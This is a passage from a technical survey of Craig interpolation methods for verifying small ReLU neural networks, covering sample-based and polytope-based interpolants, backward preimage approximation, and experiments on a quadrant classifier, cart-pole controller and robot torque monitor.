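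Any parallel hyperplane inside the gap also separates the samples, so the user can pick a stronger or weaker interpolant. Sharma and colleagues always chose the strongest, whose boundary passes through the support vectors from A. On the two-neuron network, this choice would take one fewer round, because the second guess would already be h1 + h2 ≤ 1.

Often no single hyperplane separates the samples. A formula that lists A's sample points would separate them from B's, but it would exclude every other point of A. Sharma and colleagues therefore restrict the form of the interpolant. Their algorithm picks a sample from B, finds a half-space that contains all of A's samples but not that one, discards every B sample outside the half-space, and repeats until no B samples are left. Joining the half-spaces with "and" gives a convex region. To get half-spaces joined with "or", the algorithm swaps A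 and B and negates the result. It cannot find an interpolant that needs both "and" and "or".

One example is a program that raises x and y together any number of times, then lowers both until x is 0, and reports an error if y is not 0. With each loop run at most once, A's samples are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and B's are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The algorithm returns y ≤ x + ½ and y ≥ x − ½. For whole numbers this means x = y, which holds however many times the loops run and is enough to rule out the error.

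They tried the method on ten programs of 8 to 22 lines. With up to ten samples from each side, the first guess passed both checks every time. Starting from one sample per side took between 1 and 12 rounds, usually with the same final result, and no run took longer than 0.022 seconds. On one program, two samples were enough to produce a valid interpolant, 6x < y, but only because of which points happened to be sampled. With 17 samples the result was "x < 0 or y > 0", which is the fact needed to verify the program.

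Sampling also works when a formula is hard to reason about but easy to evaluate. In another example from Sharma and colleagues, a program computes x = 4 sin²(z) and y = 4 cos²(z) for an arbitrary z, and the error requires x = 2 and y ≠ 2. Random values of z give points on a line, and the classifier returns x + y = 4. One could sample a sigmoid network just as easily by running it. But the check that A implies I still has to handle the nonlinear formula, and they warn that this can take a great deal of computation.

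The theorem guarantees that the result is an interpolant if the loop stops, but not that the loop stops. Suppose the unsafe outputs of the two-neuron network were those with y > 1, so that the only half-plane that works is h1 + h2 ≤ 1. If the loop always places the line in the middle of the gap, and the solver always returns an unsafe point on the current line, the bounds are 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, and never reach 1. Choosing the strongest boundary solves this case, but if the solver keeps returning points of A only slightly outside the current guess, the boundary moves towards the edge of the triangle without reaching it.

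### From points to polytopes

Albarghouthi and McMillan (2013) report in *Beautiful Interpolants* that this happens in practice. They found that SVMs were very sensitive to the choice of samples, and that some loops failed to stop because the samples kept getting closer to the edge of a region. Grouping random points sensibly was also difficult, and bad groupings led to complicated interpolants that did not generalise. Their method keeps the loop but samples whole regions instead of individual points.

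To sample A, the method gets one solution from the solver. It evaluates every linear inequality in A at that solution, keeps the true ones and negates the false ones. The conjunction of the resulting inequalities describes a polytope, an intersection of half-spaces that may be unbounded. Every point in the polytope makes the same inequalities in A true as the original solution did, and so satisfies A. For a ReLU layer, such a polytope corresponds to one activation pattern, which specifies which neurons are on and which are off.

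On the two-neuron network, the input x1 = 0.7, x2 = 0.5 turns both neurons on and gives the point (0.2, 0.2). That point alone gives little information. The polytope around the input contains all inputs that turn both neurons on, and their images in the plane of h1 and h2 fill the triangle except for some of its edges. One such polytope is enough to find the interpolant.

### Solving for the half-space

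The next step is to find a half-space that contains all the sampled polytopes of A and no point of B's. Albarghouthi and McMillan do this with the implication form of Farkas' lemma, because computing the convex hull of each group, the smallest convex set containing it, takes a lot of computation. Under the lemma, a list of linear inequalities that has a solution implies another inequality exactly when some non-negative weighted sum of the list is that inequality or a stronger one.

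Write the unknown half-space as g·v ≤ t, where v lists all the variables, g their coefficients, and t is a number. For every polytope P v ≤ p from A, the method looks for a row of multipliers λ with

λ ≥ 0, λP = g, λp ≤ t.

These conditions place the polytope inside the half-space. For every polytope Q v ≤ q from B, it looks for a row of multipliers μ with

μ ≥ 0, μQ = −g, μq < −t,

which places the polytope outside. Each polytope has its own multipliers, but g and t are the same for all of them. The entries of P, p, Q and q are known numbers, so every condition is linear in the unknowns, and a linear programming solver can find the half-space and the proofs that it separates the samples in one run. If the system has no solution, no single half-space separates these polytopes. (This holds for non-strict inequalities, and a small extension covers strict ones.)

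The same conditions remove private variables. A variable private to A doesn't occur in B's polytopes, so its column in Q is zero, and μQ = −g makes its coefficient in g zero. Likewise, a variable private to B has a zero column in P, so λP = g makes its coefficient in g zero.

For the two-neuron network with both neurons on, the multipliers 1, 1 and 2 from the proof-based method give g = (1, 1) for h1 and h2 and require t ≥ 1. B's polytope requires t < 1.2. The linear program can therefore return h1 + h2 ≤ t for any 1 ≤ t < 1.2, and the first guess passes both checks. If the first sample had been the pattern with both neurons off, the polytope would have been the point (0, 0) in this plane, and t could have been as low as 0. A guess such as h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5 would then fail, but one repair would be enough, because any counterexample would have at least one neuron on, and the polytope for such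 a pattern reaches the line h1 + h2 = 1.

The proof-based method also uses Farkas multipliers, but it finds them for one contradiction at a time and then combines the resulting inequalities. Here all the proofs share g and t, so they must produce the same inequality.

### Merging and splitting groups

Albarghouthi and McMillan illustrate the loop with three boxes arranged like a descending staircase. A is the union of the three regions

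- x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 3
- 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2
- 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 1

and B lies beyond the steps, with one part where x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3 and another where x ≥ 3 and 2 ≤ y ≤ 3. The first samples are the middle box and the upper part of B, and the first guess is y ≤ 2.5. The point (1, 3) refutes it and brings in the tall box on the left. The method merges the two boxes into one group and looks for a half-space that contains both. It finds x + y ≤ 4, which also contains the third box and avoids all of B, although neither the third box nor the second part of B was ever sampled. The proof-based solver MathSAT returned a nested formula that traces the individual steps. With more steps in the staircase, its formula grows, while x + y ≤ 4 stays the same.

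When the linear program has no solution, the method splits a group and separates the parts individually. Suppose the last layer of the two-neuron network computed h1 − h2, and outputs of at least 1.2 or at most −1.2 were unsafe. B then has two parts, which contain (0.6, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6). The point (0, 0) lies halfway between these points and belongs to A, so no half-plane can contain A and avoid both parts. After a split, each part of B has its own half-plane, and a possible interpolant is

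h1 − h2 ≤ 1.1 and h2 − h1 ≤ 1.1.

In general, for each group from A, the method uses "and" to join the half-spaces that separate it from the groups of B, which gives a polytope. It then joins these polytopes with "or", so the interpolant is their union. With p groups from A and q groups from B, the interpolant contains at most p·q inequalities, so merging groups keeps it short. Finding the smallest number of inequalities is NP-complete even for points in a plane, so Albarghouthi and McMillan use heuristics.

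Unlike the loop with points, this one always stops. A formula with m inequalities has at most 2ᵐ different sample polytopes, because each inequality is either true or false. Every failed check adds a new polytope, since the current guess already handles all the earlier ones correctly. The method never re-forms a group it has split, so merging and splitting can't go on forever either. In the worst case, every group shrinks to a single polytope. If no half-space over the shared variables separates a polytope of A from one of B, then A and B have a common solution, which in a safety query is a real violation. The loop is therefore complete, meaning that it returns either an interpolant or a counterexample. But 2ᵐ is enormous for all but small networks, so the guarantee is only useful if the loop stops long before it has sampled every activation pattern.

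### Measurements

Albarghouthi and McMillan ran three kinds of tests, all on programs. In the first, they built their method into a verifier and tried it on 30 small C programs whose proofs need a numerical fact about a loop. It proved all 30, with a limit of 60 seconds per program. CPAchecker and UFO, two of the leading verifiers at the time, proved 17 each, and two configurations of the tool InvGen proved 21 and 18. Part of the advantage came from a heuristic that looks for one interpolant to fit every pass through the same loop. Feed-forward networks have no loops, so these scores are weaker evidence about networks than they seem.

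The second test is closer to a network cut in the middle. The formula describes two loops with n steps each, and every step has two alternatives, as a ReLU does. A and B have 2ⁿ cases each, which gives 4ⁿ combinations, yet the equation x = y at the cut is an interpolant. For n = 10, the solver Z3 took 160 seconds to refute the whole formula, and the sampling method took 1.4 seconds. For larger n, Z3 gave no answer. The formula was chosen because it has a simple interpolant, which a trained network may not have.

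The last test compared the interpolants themselves with those of iZ3, a proof-based tool described in McMillan's *Interpolants from Z3 proofs*. iZ3 splits Z3's proofs into small lemmas and passes them to a second prover that can interpolate. The test program was part of an SSH client, with its main loop unrolled up to 30 times. An interpolant's size is the number of operators and variables in its formula.

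| Loop iterations | Size, iZ3 | Time, iZ3 (s) | Size, sampling | Time, sampling (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 447 | 0.47 | 2 | 7.3 |
| 14 | 762 | 0.88 | 11 | 19.8 |
| 24 | 47 | 0.86 | 45 | 138 |
| 28 | 11 | 0.89 | 2 | 31 |

The sampled interpolant was never larger than the one from the proof, and at 12 iterations it was more than 200 times smaller. But it always took longer to compute, and at 24 iterations it took about 160 times longer. This program has few execution paths, so a direct proof is quick and a summary can save little time.

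### Proofs or samples

The main attraction of sampling is that it favours simple interpolants. It tries one inequality first and adds more only when the linear program or a check shows they are needed, while a proof may contribute a separate inequality for every case. On the two-neuron network, McMillan's rules can produce seven inequalities for a region that needs one. However, proof-based interpolants can also be simplified afterwards. *Simple Interpolants for Linear Arithmetic* (Scholl, Pigorsch and colleagues, 2014) reduces the number of inequalities by rearranging the proof and by using linear programming and SMT solving. The comparison with iZ3 was made a year earlier, so it doesn't show how much of the difference in size would remain after such simplification.

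Computing an interpolant from a proof takes fewer solver calls than computing one from samples. One refutation of A and B together yields an interpolant, or even several of different strengths. The loop with point samples needed seven calls on the two-neuron network, two for the first samples and five for checks. But the loop's calls are smaller, because each involves only one side of the cut. With 20 ReLUs on each side and a single inequality as the guess, the loop could run for about half a million rounds before it lost its advantage, in the worst case for both methods. If the solver has already refuted A and B, extracting an interpolant from the proof takes almost no extra computation, and there is little reason to use sampling.

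The loop also treats the solver as a black box, using only its yes-or-no answer and, when the check fails, a counterexample. A fast network verifier that can't output proofs can therefore still do the checking, which matters because general-purpose SMT solvers are slow on networks. *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (Dathathri, Gao and Murray, 2019) applied the polytope method to networks and used a specialised verifier to check that A implies I. This check was still the slowest step, and the running time grew exponentially with the width of the layers.

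The proof-based method and the polytope method are both complete for linear real arithmetic, meaning that they always end with an answer, given enough time and memory. Neither point samples nor the restricted shapes of Sharma and colleagues offer this guarantee, and the restricted shapes can miss an existing interpolant.

In high dimension, samples constrain a separating hyperplane only weakly. In n dimensions, some hyperplane separates any n + 1 points in general position, however they are labeled. For an image with 784 pixels, a hyperplane can therefore fit up to 785 such samples under any labeling, and the fit may reflect nothing about the network. The loop then needs many counterexamples before the boundary stops changing. If the interpolant requires several half-spaces, learning it is also hard in theory. Sharma and colleagues cite a result that no algorithm can learn an intersection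 of even two half-spaces in polynomial time from arbitrary data unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not.

Polytopes carry more information per sample, but each one enlarges the linear program. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, a polytope has roughly three inequalities per neuron and two per input, so it adds about 500 unknown multipliers. A thousand activation patterns would add half a million, and the layer can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Proof-based interpolation avoids the search for a direction because it takes the multipliers from the solver's arithmetic, but the same complexity makes the proof longer and often the interpolant larger.

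### Curved boundaries

A curved boundary sometimes gives a simpler interpolant than flat ones. Let A be the disc x² + y² ≤ 1 and B the region x² + y² ≥ 4 outside a larger circle. An interpolant made of linear inequalities needs at least four, because any triangle around the disc has a corner in B. The single quadratic inequality x² + y² < 2 is also an interpolant.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation over Unbounded Domains by Separating Semialgebraic Sets*, compute such interpolants directly, without samples. They look for a polynomial h that is positive on A and negative on B. To prove that h is positive wherever the polynomials f₁, …, fₘ are all non-negative, it is enough to write

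h = σ₀ + σ₁f₁ + … + σₘfₘ,

where every σ is a sum of squares of polynomials, and therefore never negative, and σ₀ is always positive. The σs take over the role of Farkas multipliers, and Rümmer mentions this as one way to extend proof-based interpolation to nonlinear arithmetic. In the disc example, h = 2 − x² − y² equals 1 + (1 − x² − y²), which is positive on A. On B, −h equals 2 + (x² + y² − 4), which is positive too. Once one fixes the degrees of the polynomials, finding the σs is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program that solvers handle in polynomial time.

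Earlier versions of this method required all variables to be bounded, a requirement that Wu and colleagues remove. A separating polynomial may not exist if the regions stretch to infinity, so they also allow h to contain √(1 + ‖x‖²) multiplied by a second polynomial. They prove that a separator of this form exists if the two regions also stay apart at infinity. In one example, the solver found such a separator in 0.02 seconds using polynomials of degree 3, while an ordinary polynomial had to have degree 4. Because the solver works with rounded numbers, they confirmed each result symbolically.

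Their examples have between two and five variables, and none comes from a neural network. A general polynomial of degree 4 in 784 pixel variables has about 16 billion coefficients, so the method would need to exploit a lot of structure to work on images. Curves are also less needed for ReLU networks, because linear inequalities can always describe an interpolant exactly, though perhaps with many pieces.

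Samples can also guide the search for interpolants with curved boundaries. The tool *NIL* (2021) treats a nonlinear interpolant as a classifier and runs the same loop of sampling, guessing and refining. A related method trains a neural network to serve as the interpolant. Wu and colleagues point out that these approaches depend on quantifier elimination, whose running time can grow doubly exponentially, to guarantee that they finish.

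### Learning where to sample

The loop doesn't specify which samples to take first, but a learned model can choose them. Wu and Kobayashi (2025), in *Learning Simple Interpolants for Linear Integer Arithmetic*, complement an existing solver's logical methods with a small model that selects parts of the input problem for the solver to work with. This guidance reduced the complexity of Z3's interpolants by up to 47.3% and that of older solvers' interpolants by up to 69.1%.

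Wu and Kobayashi present the method as a tool for verifying software and hardware, not neural networks. It also works with integers, whereas the formula for a ReLU network has real-valued variables. Quantized networks, whose weights and activations take only a limited set of values, would be a closer match.

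## Propagating interpolants backwards through the layers

An interpolant between two layers describes hidden values, but a safety query is about inputs. Dathathri and colleagues therefore start from a set of outputs and work back one layer at a time. At each layer they compute an interpolant with the polytope method, then use it as the target for the layer before. The last interpolant describes, in a few linear inequalities, which inputs can lead to the chosen outputs.

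### Preimages and what they prove

The preimage of an output set S is the set of inputs that a network maps into S. For a network that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right, the preimage of "left" is the set of states in which the network pushes left. Dathathri and colleagues point out that this preimage can explain what makes the cart go left, while methods that compute output ranges from input ranges cannot do so directly.

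*The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) describes how to compute exact preimages for ReLU networks. Going back through a layer's weighted sums only requires substituting them into the inequalities that describe S. Going back through its ReLUs produces a separate polytope for each activation pattern, so the number of polytopes can grow exponentially.

Dathathri and colleagues instead compute an over-approximation O and an under-approximation U of the preimage. Suppose S is the set of unsafe outputs and W is the input set of a safety query.

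- If W and O have no point in common, no input in W produces an unsafe output, and the property holds.
- If W and U have a point in common, that point is a real violation.
- If W overlaps O but not U, the query stays open.

An open query is still smaller than the original, because only the points in both W and O are in doubt. The solver that finds this overlap also returns a point in it, and running the network on that point takes almost no time. If the output is unsafe, the query is settled. If it is safe, one can add the point to the samples and compute a tighter O, or pass the overlap to an ordinary verifier.

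The same algorithm produces both sets. To get U, one computes an over-approximation of the inputs whose outputs lie *outside* S and negates it. Any input outside this over-approximation must have its output in S.

### One layer at a time

Let g₁, …, gₙ be the layers of the network, and let yᵣ(x) be the output of layer r on input x, with y₀(x) = x. The algorithm first samples inputs, at random or from the training data, and keeps a finite list X of those whose outputs fall outside S.

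The first target is Oₙ₊₁ = S. At layer r, the algorithm already has a region Oᵣ₊₁ that contains every output of layer r from which the rest of the network reaches S. With p as the input to layer r, it sets up two formulas:

Aᵣ: gᵣ(p) lies in Oᵣ₊₁

Bᵣ: p = yᵣ₋₁(x) for some x in X

Aᵣ describes the values that layer r sends into the target. Bᵣ lists the values that reach layer r when the network runs on the samples. The two formulas share only p, the input to layer r, so an interpolant defines a region of these inputs that contains everything satisfying Aᵣ and none of the sampled values. The algorithm takes this region as Oᵣ and moves back to layer r − 1. After layer 1, it returns O₁, a region of network inputs.

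In the earlier examples, A contained the first part of the network and B the rest. Here A contains a single layer and the target behind it, and a list of examples replaces everything in front. As with a single cut, this keeps each query small. A network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons has 2⁶⁴ activation patterns, but each layer alone has only 65,536. However, the algorithm has to find an interpolant at every layer and may check each layer many times.

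### Why the steps fit together

An interpolant exists only if Aᵣ and Bᵣ contradict each other, so the algorithm could not continue if they had a common solution. Dathathri and colleagues use two lemmas to prove that this cannot happen.

**Lemma 1.** *If Oᵣ₊₁ contains none of the samples' values after layer r, then Aᵣ and Bᵣ contradict each other.* Suppose some p satisfies both Aᵣ and Bᵣ. Then p is the value that reaches layer r for some sample x, by Bᵣ, so gᵣ(p) is that sample's value after layer r. This value lies in Oᵣ₊₁, by Aᵣ, which contradicts the assumption.

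**Lemma 2.** *Under the same assumption, there is a region Iᵣ that contains every input to layer r from which the network reaches S, and none of the samples' values before layer r.* Craig's theorem gives an interpolant that defines Iᵣ. This region avoids the samples because the interpolant contradicts Bᵣ. If the network reaches S from p, it also reaches S from gᵣ(p), so gᵣ(p) lies in Oᵣ₊₁. Hence p satisfies Aᵣ, which implies the interpolant, so p lies in Iᵣ.

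The induction starts at the output. The algorithm kept only samples whose outputs lie outside S, so Lemma 1 applies to the last layer. Lemma 2 then gives a region that avoids the samples' values one layer earlier, which is the condition Lemma 1 requires for the next step back. The algorithm follows the same samples through every layer because if an interpolant included any sample's hidden value, A and B would have a common solution at the previous layer, and no interpolant would exist there.

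The resulting theorem is that the algorithm always stops and returns an over-approximation of the preimage that contains none of the samples. The proof that it stops comes from the polytope method of Albarghouthi and McMillan. Dathathri and colleagues replace that method's rules for merging and splitting groups, so the proof carries over only if their rules never re-form a group they have split.

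Dathathri and colleagues call the theorem "soundness and completeness", but they use completeness in a narrower sense than for a verifier, meaning only that the algorithm always returns a region. That region may be too loose to settle a particular safety query. At each layer, the exact set of values that satisfy Aᵣ would be a valid interpolant, and using it every time would give the exact preimage. The set of all values except the samples would also be valid, but it would prove almost nothing. Because the theorem allows any valid interpolant, a useful result depends on the polytope method's preference for simple shapes, which Dathathri and colleagues justify by observing that the concepts networks learn are often simple.

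### The two-neuron network, backwards

No input in the box makes the two-neuron network produce 1.2, so let S be the outputs with y ≥ 0.8 instead. Suppose the only sample is x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0.5, where both neurons are off and y = 0, which is outside S. Suppose also that each interpolant's boundary goes in the middle of the available gap.

At the last layer, A is h1 + h2 ≥ 0.8, and B is h1 = h2 = 0. The interpolant is h1 + h2 ≥ 0.4. At the first layer, A becomes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2) ≥ 0.4. Every point of the box that satisfies this has x1 ≥ 0.4, while the sample has x1 = 0.2, so the interpolant is

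x1 ≥ 0.3.

This over-approximation is correct but loose, since an output of 0.8 or more requires x1 ≥ 0.8. Much of the slack comes from the last layer. If the region there had been exact, the first layer's boundary would have been at 0.5, halfway between 0.2 and 0.8. Each layer adds slack to the region propagated from the layer after it, so errors can build up in a deep network.

More samples limit this loss of precision. Adding the sample x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0, where y = 0.5, moves the last layer's boundary to 0.65, and the final result becomes x1 ≥ 0.575. This one sample tightens the boundaries at both layers because the algorithm uses it at both.

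For the under-approximation, we start from the outputs with y < 0.8 and the sample x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5, where y = 1. The last layer gives h1 + h2 ≤ 0.9. In the box, this requires x1 ≤ 0.95, so the first layer gives x1 ≤ 0.975. Negating it gives U, the inputs with x1 > 0.975, all of which certainly produce an output of at least 0.8. Three queries then have three different outcomes:

| Inputs in W | Overlaps O (x1 ≥ 0.575)? | Overlaps U (x1 > 0.975)? | Result |
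|---|---|---|---|
| box with x1 ≤ 0.5 | no | no | safe |
| box with x1 ≤ 0.7 | yes | no | open, though actually safe |
| whole box | yes | yes | real violation |

For the open query, a direct verifier would only have to search the strip with x1 between 0.575 and 0.7.

### Keeping the search small

**Bounds.** Many values that satisfy Aᵣ can never occur, and an interpolant has no need to include them. Before going backwards, the algorithm therefore goes forwards once and computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, starting from the bounds on the inputs. For a ReLU whose input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it replaces the bent line with the triangle around it:

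y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

In the two-neuron network, the first neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so the last inequality is h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2. The triangles remove the "or", so a linear program can find lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. The algorithm adds these bounds to Aᵣ, which Dathathri and colleagues found made the checks significantly faster. But the final region is then an over-approximation only for inputs within the original bounds.

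The polytope method checks each guess against both A and B. The check against B is easy here because B is a finite list of points, and Dathathri and colleagues use Z3 for it. For the check on A, they use PLNN-v, a specialised verifier for piecewise-linear networks that Bunel and colleagues published in 2018.

PLNN-v takes a network with one output and looks for an input that makes this output positive, so the question has to be put in that form. An inequality a·v ≤ b holds when b − a·v is at least 0. A condition that joins several inequalities with "and" holds when the smallest of these differences is at least 0, and one that joins them with "or" holds when the largest is. Max-pooling layers, which are common in networks and output the largest of several numbers, can compute the largest difference, and also the smallest if one flips the signs before and after. Attaching such layers to layer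 r gives a network whose output is positive when a value satisfies A but lies outside the guess, apart from borderline cases where the output is exactly 0.

When no single hyperplane separates two groups of polytopes, the method must choose which polytopes to remove from their group. Albarghouthi and McMillan use Z3's *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the constraints that already conflict. Computing a core is slow, so Dathathri and colleagues use trial hyperplanes instead. They compute a hyperplane between one polytope from each group, then go through the others. If a polytope is already on the correct side, they keep it. Otherwise, they look for a new hyperplane that puts it and the polytopes kept so far on their correct sides. If none exists, they set the polytope aside, and at the end they split off all the polytopes they set aside. The result can depend on the order, because a poor first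 pair may exclude polytopes that one hyperplane could have separated.

The original method merges polytopes whose formulas look similar, which doesn't help here because polytopes from the same ReLU layer all have similar formulas. Dathathri and colleagues instead place a new polytope in the group with the closest activation pattern, measured by Hamming distance, which is the number of neurons that are on in one pattern and off in the other. If only a few neurons differ, the layer should behave similarly on both polytopes, so one hyperplane is more likely to suit both.

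### A quadrant classifier

The first experiment uses a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs, and four outputs, one for each quadrant of the plane. It classifies 99.65% of held-out points correctly. Dathathri and colleagues approximated the region that the network labels as the third quadrant, where both inputs are negative. The algorithm produced an over-approximation made of five polytopes from 150 samples outside this region, and an under-approximation made of two polytopes from 50 samples inside it.

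The two regions nearly coincide, and both show that the network mislabels parts of the third and fourth quadrants. The network certainly mislabels any fourth-quadrant point inside the under-approximation and any third-quadrant point outside the over-approximation. The regions also show where the network errs, while test accuracy only measures how often it errs on a sample of points.

They then trained networks with two to four hidden layers and 5 to 20 neurons per layer on the same task, and timed the under-approximation. The running time grew exponentially with the width of the layers and almost linearly with their number. This fits the design, since another layer adds another similar interpolant, while another neuron can double the number of activation patterns within a layer. The plot's time axis goes up to 3,000 seconds, although the largest network has only 80 hidden neurons. The aircraft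 networks of 2017 have 50 neurons per layer, and a layer of that width has about a billion times as many activation patterns as a layer of 20.

Another test used the two approximations to check robustness on a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons. For each of 50 points in the third quadrant, Z3 looked for an input within 0.5 in each coordinate that the network might label differently. A point is robust if all the inputs in that range lie in the under-approximation, and not robust if any of them lies outside the over-approximation. The method settled 49 of the 50 points, and the checks took 1.4 seconds in total.

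That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a perturbation of 0.5 is very large here. The box around each point is as big as the quadrant. It crosses into another quadrant unless both of the point's coordinates are −0.5 or less, which is true in only a quarter of the third quadrant. For most points, even a perfect classifier would fail this test, and it is easy to find an input with a different label. Dathathri and colleagues give one total for points proved robust and points proved not robust, so it is unclear how many of the 49 needed more than a counterexample.

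### Balancing a pole

Cart-pole is a standard control problem with four inputs: the cart's position x and speed ẋ, and the pole's angle θ and angular speed θ̇. The network has two hidden layers, was trained by trial and error, and averages the maximum score of 200 over 100 runs. Dathathri and colleagues computed over-approximations of the sets of inputs that lead to "left" and "right", each in under five minutes. Since these are the only two outputs, negating the over-approximation for one gives an under-approximation for the other.

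Each over-approximation consists of two half-spaces joined by "or". Dathathri (2020), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification*, his doctoral thesis, gives the one for "left" as

−0.335x − 0.06ẋ + 0.918θ + 0.202θ̇ ≤ −0.665, or

−0.110x + 0.156ẋ + 0.950θ + 0.245θ̇ ≤ −0.015.

The signs make sense. A pole leaning left has a negative angle, which lowers both sums and favours a push to the left. A cart on the left side of the track has a negative position, which raises both sums and favours a push to the right, back towards the centre.

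Dathathri and colleagues then replaced the network with this rule, which pushes left whenever one of the inequalities holds and right otherwise. The rule also scored 200. They take this as evidence that the approximation closely matches the exact preimage. The evidence is weak, because balancing the pole is easy enough that many different linear rules do it perfectly, and two such rules can still disagree in many states.

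The proofs about the network do not depend on the score. One property is that if each of the four quantities is at most 0.1 in size, the angular speed is at most 0.5 one time step later. For every state in the over-approximation of "left", the proof assumes a push to the left and works out the next state from the laws of motion, and it does the same for "right". One of these two cases covers whatever the network does in a given state. The laws of motion contain sines and cosines, so Dathathri and colleagues used dReal, a solver that can handle them. dReal proved the property in 0.124 seconds.

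With a limit of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the property is false. For this check they switched to the under-approximations, since a counterexample is real only if the network definitely takes the assumed action. In 0.037 seconds, dReal found the state x = −0.09, ẋ = −0.09, θ = 0, θ̇ = 0.097, from which the angular speed reaches 0.31. We can confirm the action from the two inequalities above, whose left-hand sides are about 0.055 and 0.020 in this state. Neither holds, so the network must push right.

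In this experiment the interpolants help verify a property that combines the network with nonlinear physics, which a verifier for networks alone could not do. dReal only had to handle a few half-spaces instead of two layers of ReLUs. But the property covers a single time step. Proving that the pole never falls would require a set of states that the controller never leaves, which is the kind of set that interpolation finds for circuits and programs with loops.

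### An interpolant as a run-time monitor

In the last experiment, a network controls a swimming robot with three links. The network has eight inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs, which are the torques τ1 and τ2 at the robot's joints. A separate monitor should raise an alarm if the torques could be large, meaning |τ1| + |τ2| ≥ 1. The controller receives the true state, but the monitor receives a noisy reading in which each of the eight values may be off by up to 0.1, so its check must cover every state within that range.

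To do this exactly, the monitor would have to solve a verification query about the whole network for every reading. Dathathri and colleagues instead computed an over-approximation of the high-torque inputs once, in advance, so the monitor only has to check whether the small box around the reading overlaps this approximation. Because readings range from −2 to 2, they computed it for inputs from −2.1 to 2.1 to allow for the noise. On 50 readings from the robot's training, Z3 took an average of 0.14 seconds per check.

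Because the stored region is an over-approximation, the monitor never misses a state that could cause a large torque, as long as the noise stays within its limit. It can raise false alarms, however, and would be useless if it raised them constantly. Dathathri and colleagues report the speed of the check but not the false alarm rate.

A check of 0.14 seconds allows about seven readings per second, which is slow for controlling a robot. They suggest checking the polytopes in parallel. Using a general solver at this stage is also more than the task requires. A box that extends r in every direction around a reading v overlaps the half-space g·v ≤ t exactly when

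g·v − r(|g₁| + … + |g₈|) ≤ t.

If the reading fails this test for any one inequality of a polytope, the box can't overlap that polytope. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the reading passes the test for every inequality of some polytope would therefore still miss no overlaps. It would raise slightly more false alarms, because a box can overlap every half-space of a polytope without overlapping the polytope itself. But it would need only a few multiplications and additions per inequality.

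### How far the method reaches

The three tasks have two, four and eight inputs. The number of inputs matters because the theorem guarantees precision only at the samples. In two dimensions, 150 samples correspond to a grid of about 12 by 12 points, which leaves little room for error between samples if the region is simple. A grid with the same spacing in eight dimensions has about 430 million points, and no realistic number of samples could match that spacing for an image with 784 pixels. The result would still be sound for such images, but its precision would depend almost entirely on whether the true preimage has a simple shape.

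Adding samples after each spurious counterexample would help, and the theorem guarantees that the new region excludes them. However, these samples are points, not polytopes, so this outer loop might never finish, unlike the polytope method within a layer.

The method's speed is also an advantage only if there are many queries. The 1.4 seconds for 50 robustness checks exclude the time spent computing the two approximations. If a direct verifier took one second per query, an approximation that took five minutes to compute would save time overall only after about 300 queries. Dathathri and colleagues do not time a direct verifier on their tasks, but they say that direct verification is preferable for checking only a few simple properties. The main argument for their method is that its results can be reused, since the monitor, the cart-pole proofs and the readable control rule all use a region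 that the algorithm computes once.

They proposed combining the method with existing verifiers, and with training, so that networks learn to satisfy a property. In his thesis, Dathathri pursued training without interpolants, instead sending numerical bounds forwards through the network. That work covers larger tasks such as labeling images and generating text.

Later research on preimages has mostly abandoned interpolation. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, cite the exponential running time of the 2019 method as a reason to look for an alternative. They compute preimages from linear bounds and report results for an image classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, far larger than the networks in the 2019 experiments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, extend that approach and describe the complexity of the interpolation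 method as exponential in the number of hidden neurons. In the 2019 measurements, however, the time grew exponentially only with the width of the layers, not with their number. This difference is of little help in practice, because most useful networks have wide layers.

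## Generalising from one input to a region with a single solver query

Labbaf and colleagues start from one input, whereas Dathathri and colleagues work backwards from a set of outputs. Labbaf and colleagues run the network to find the input's class, then have an SMT solver prove that the network assigns that class to the input. The result is already known, so they make the query only to get the proof. The interpolant from that proof describes a region that contains the input, and the network assigns the same class to every point in the region.

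### A region that comes out of the proof

Let s be the input and c its class. The network is cut at its inputs, with

A: x₁ = s₁, x₂ = s₂, …, xₘ = sₘ

B: the formula for the network, the permitted range of each input, and the claim that some other class scores higher than c.

The interpolant is then a condition on x₁, …, xₘ that s satisfies and no permitted input of another class can. Labbaf and colleagues call any condition that guarantees a class in this way a *space explanation*. Joining the explanations of several inputs of the same class with "or" gives another valid explanation. If every class has explanations, the decision boundaries must lie in the space those explanations leave uncovered.

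A local robustness proof gives the same kind of guarantee, but for a region that the user chooses first, usually all inputs that differ from s by at most ε in each feature. The verifier may return a counterexample, and finding the largest safe ε takes several queries. Interpolation from a single input needs no ε and can't produce a counterexample, because the network assigns class c to s. However, the user has little control over what the region contains.

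It may not even contain a small box around s. In the two-neuron network with the input x1 = x2 = 0.5 and unsafe outputs y ≥ 1.2, the better of the two proofs gave the Farkas interpolant

x1 ≤ 0.5, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2.

All three boundaries pass through the input, so increasing x1 alone by any amount gives a point outside the region. The boundary of every Farkas interpolant for a single input passes through that input, because the inequalities in A hold with equality at s, and so does any weighted sum of them.

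The dual interpolant from the same proof is x1 < 1.1, x1 + x2 < 2.2 and x1 − x2 < 1.2, which leaves some room. Changing every input by at most ε changes a weighted sum g·x by at most ε(|g₁| + … + |gₘ|), so the inequality g·x < b survives any change smaller than

(b − g·s) / (|g₁| + … + |gₘ|).

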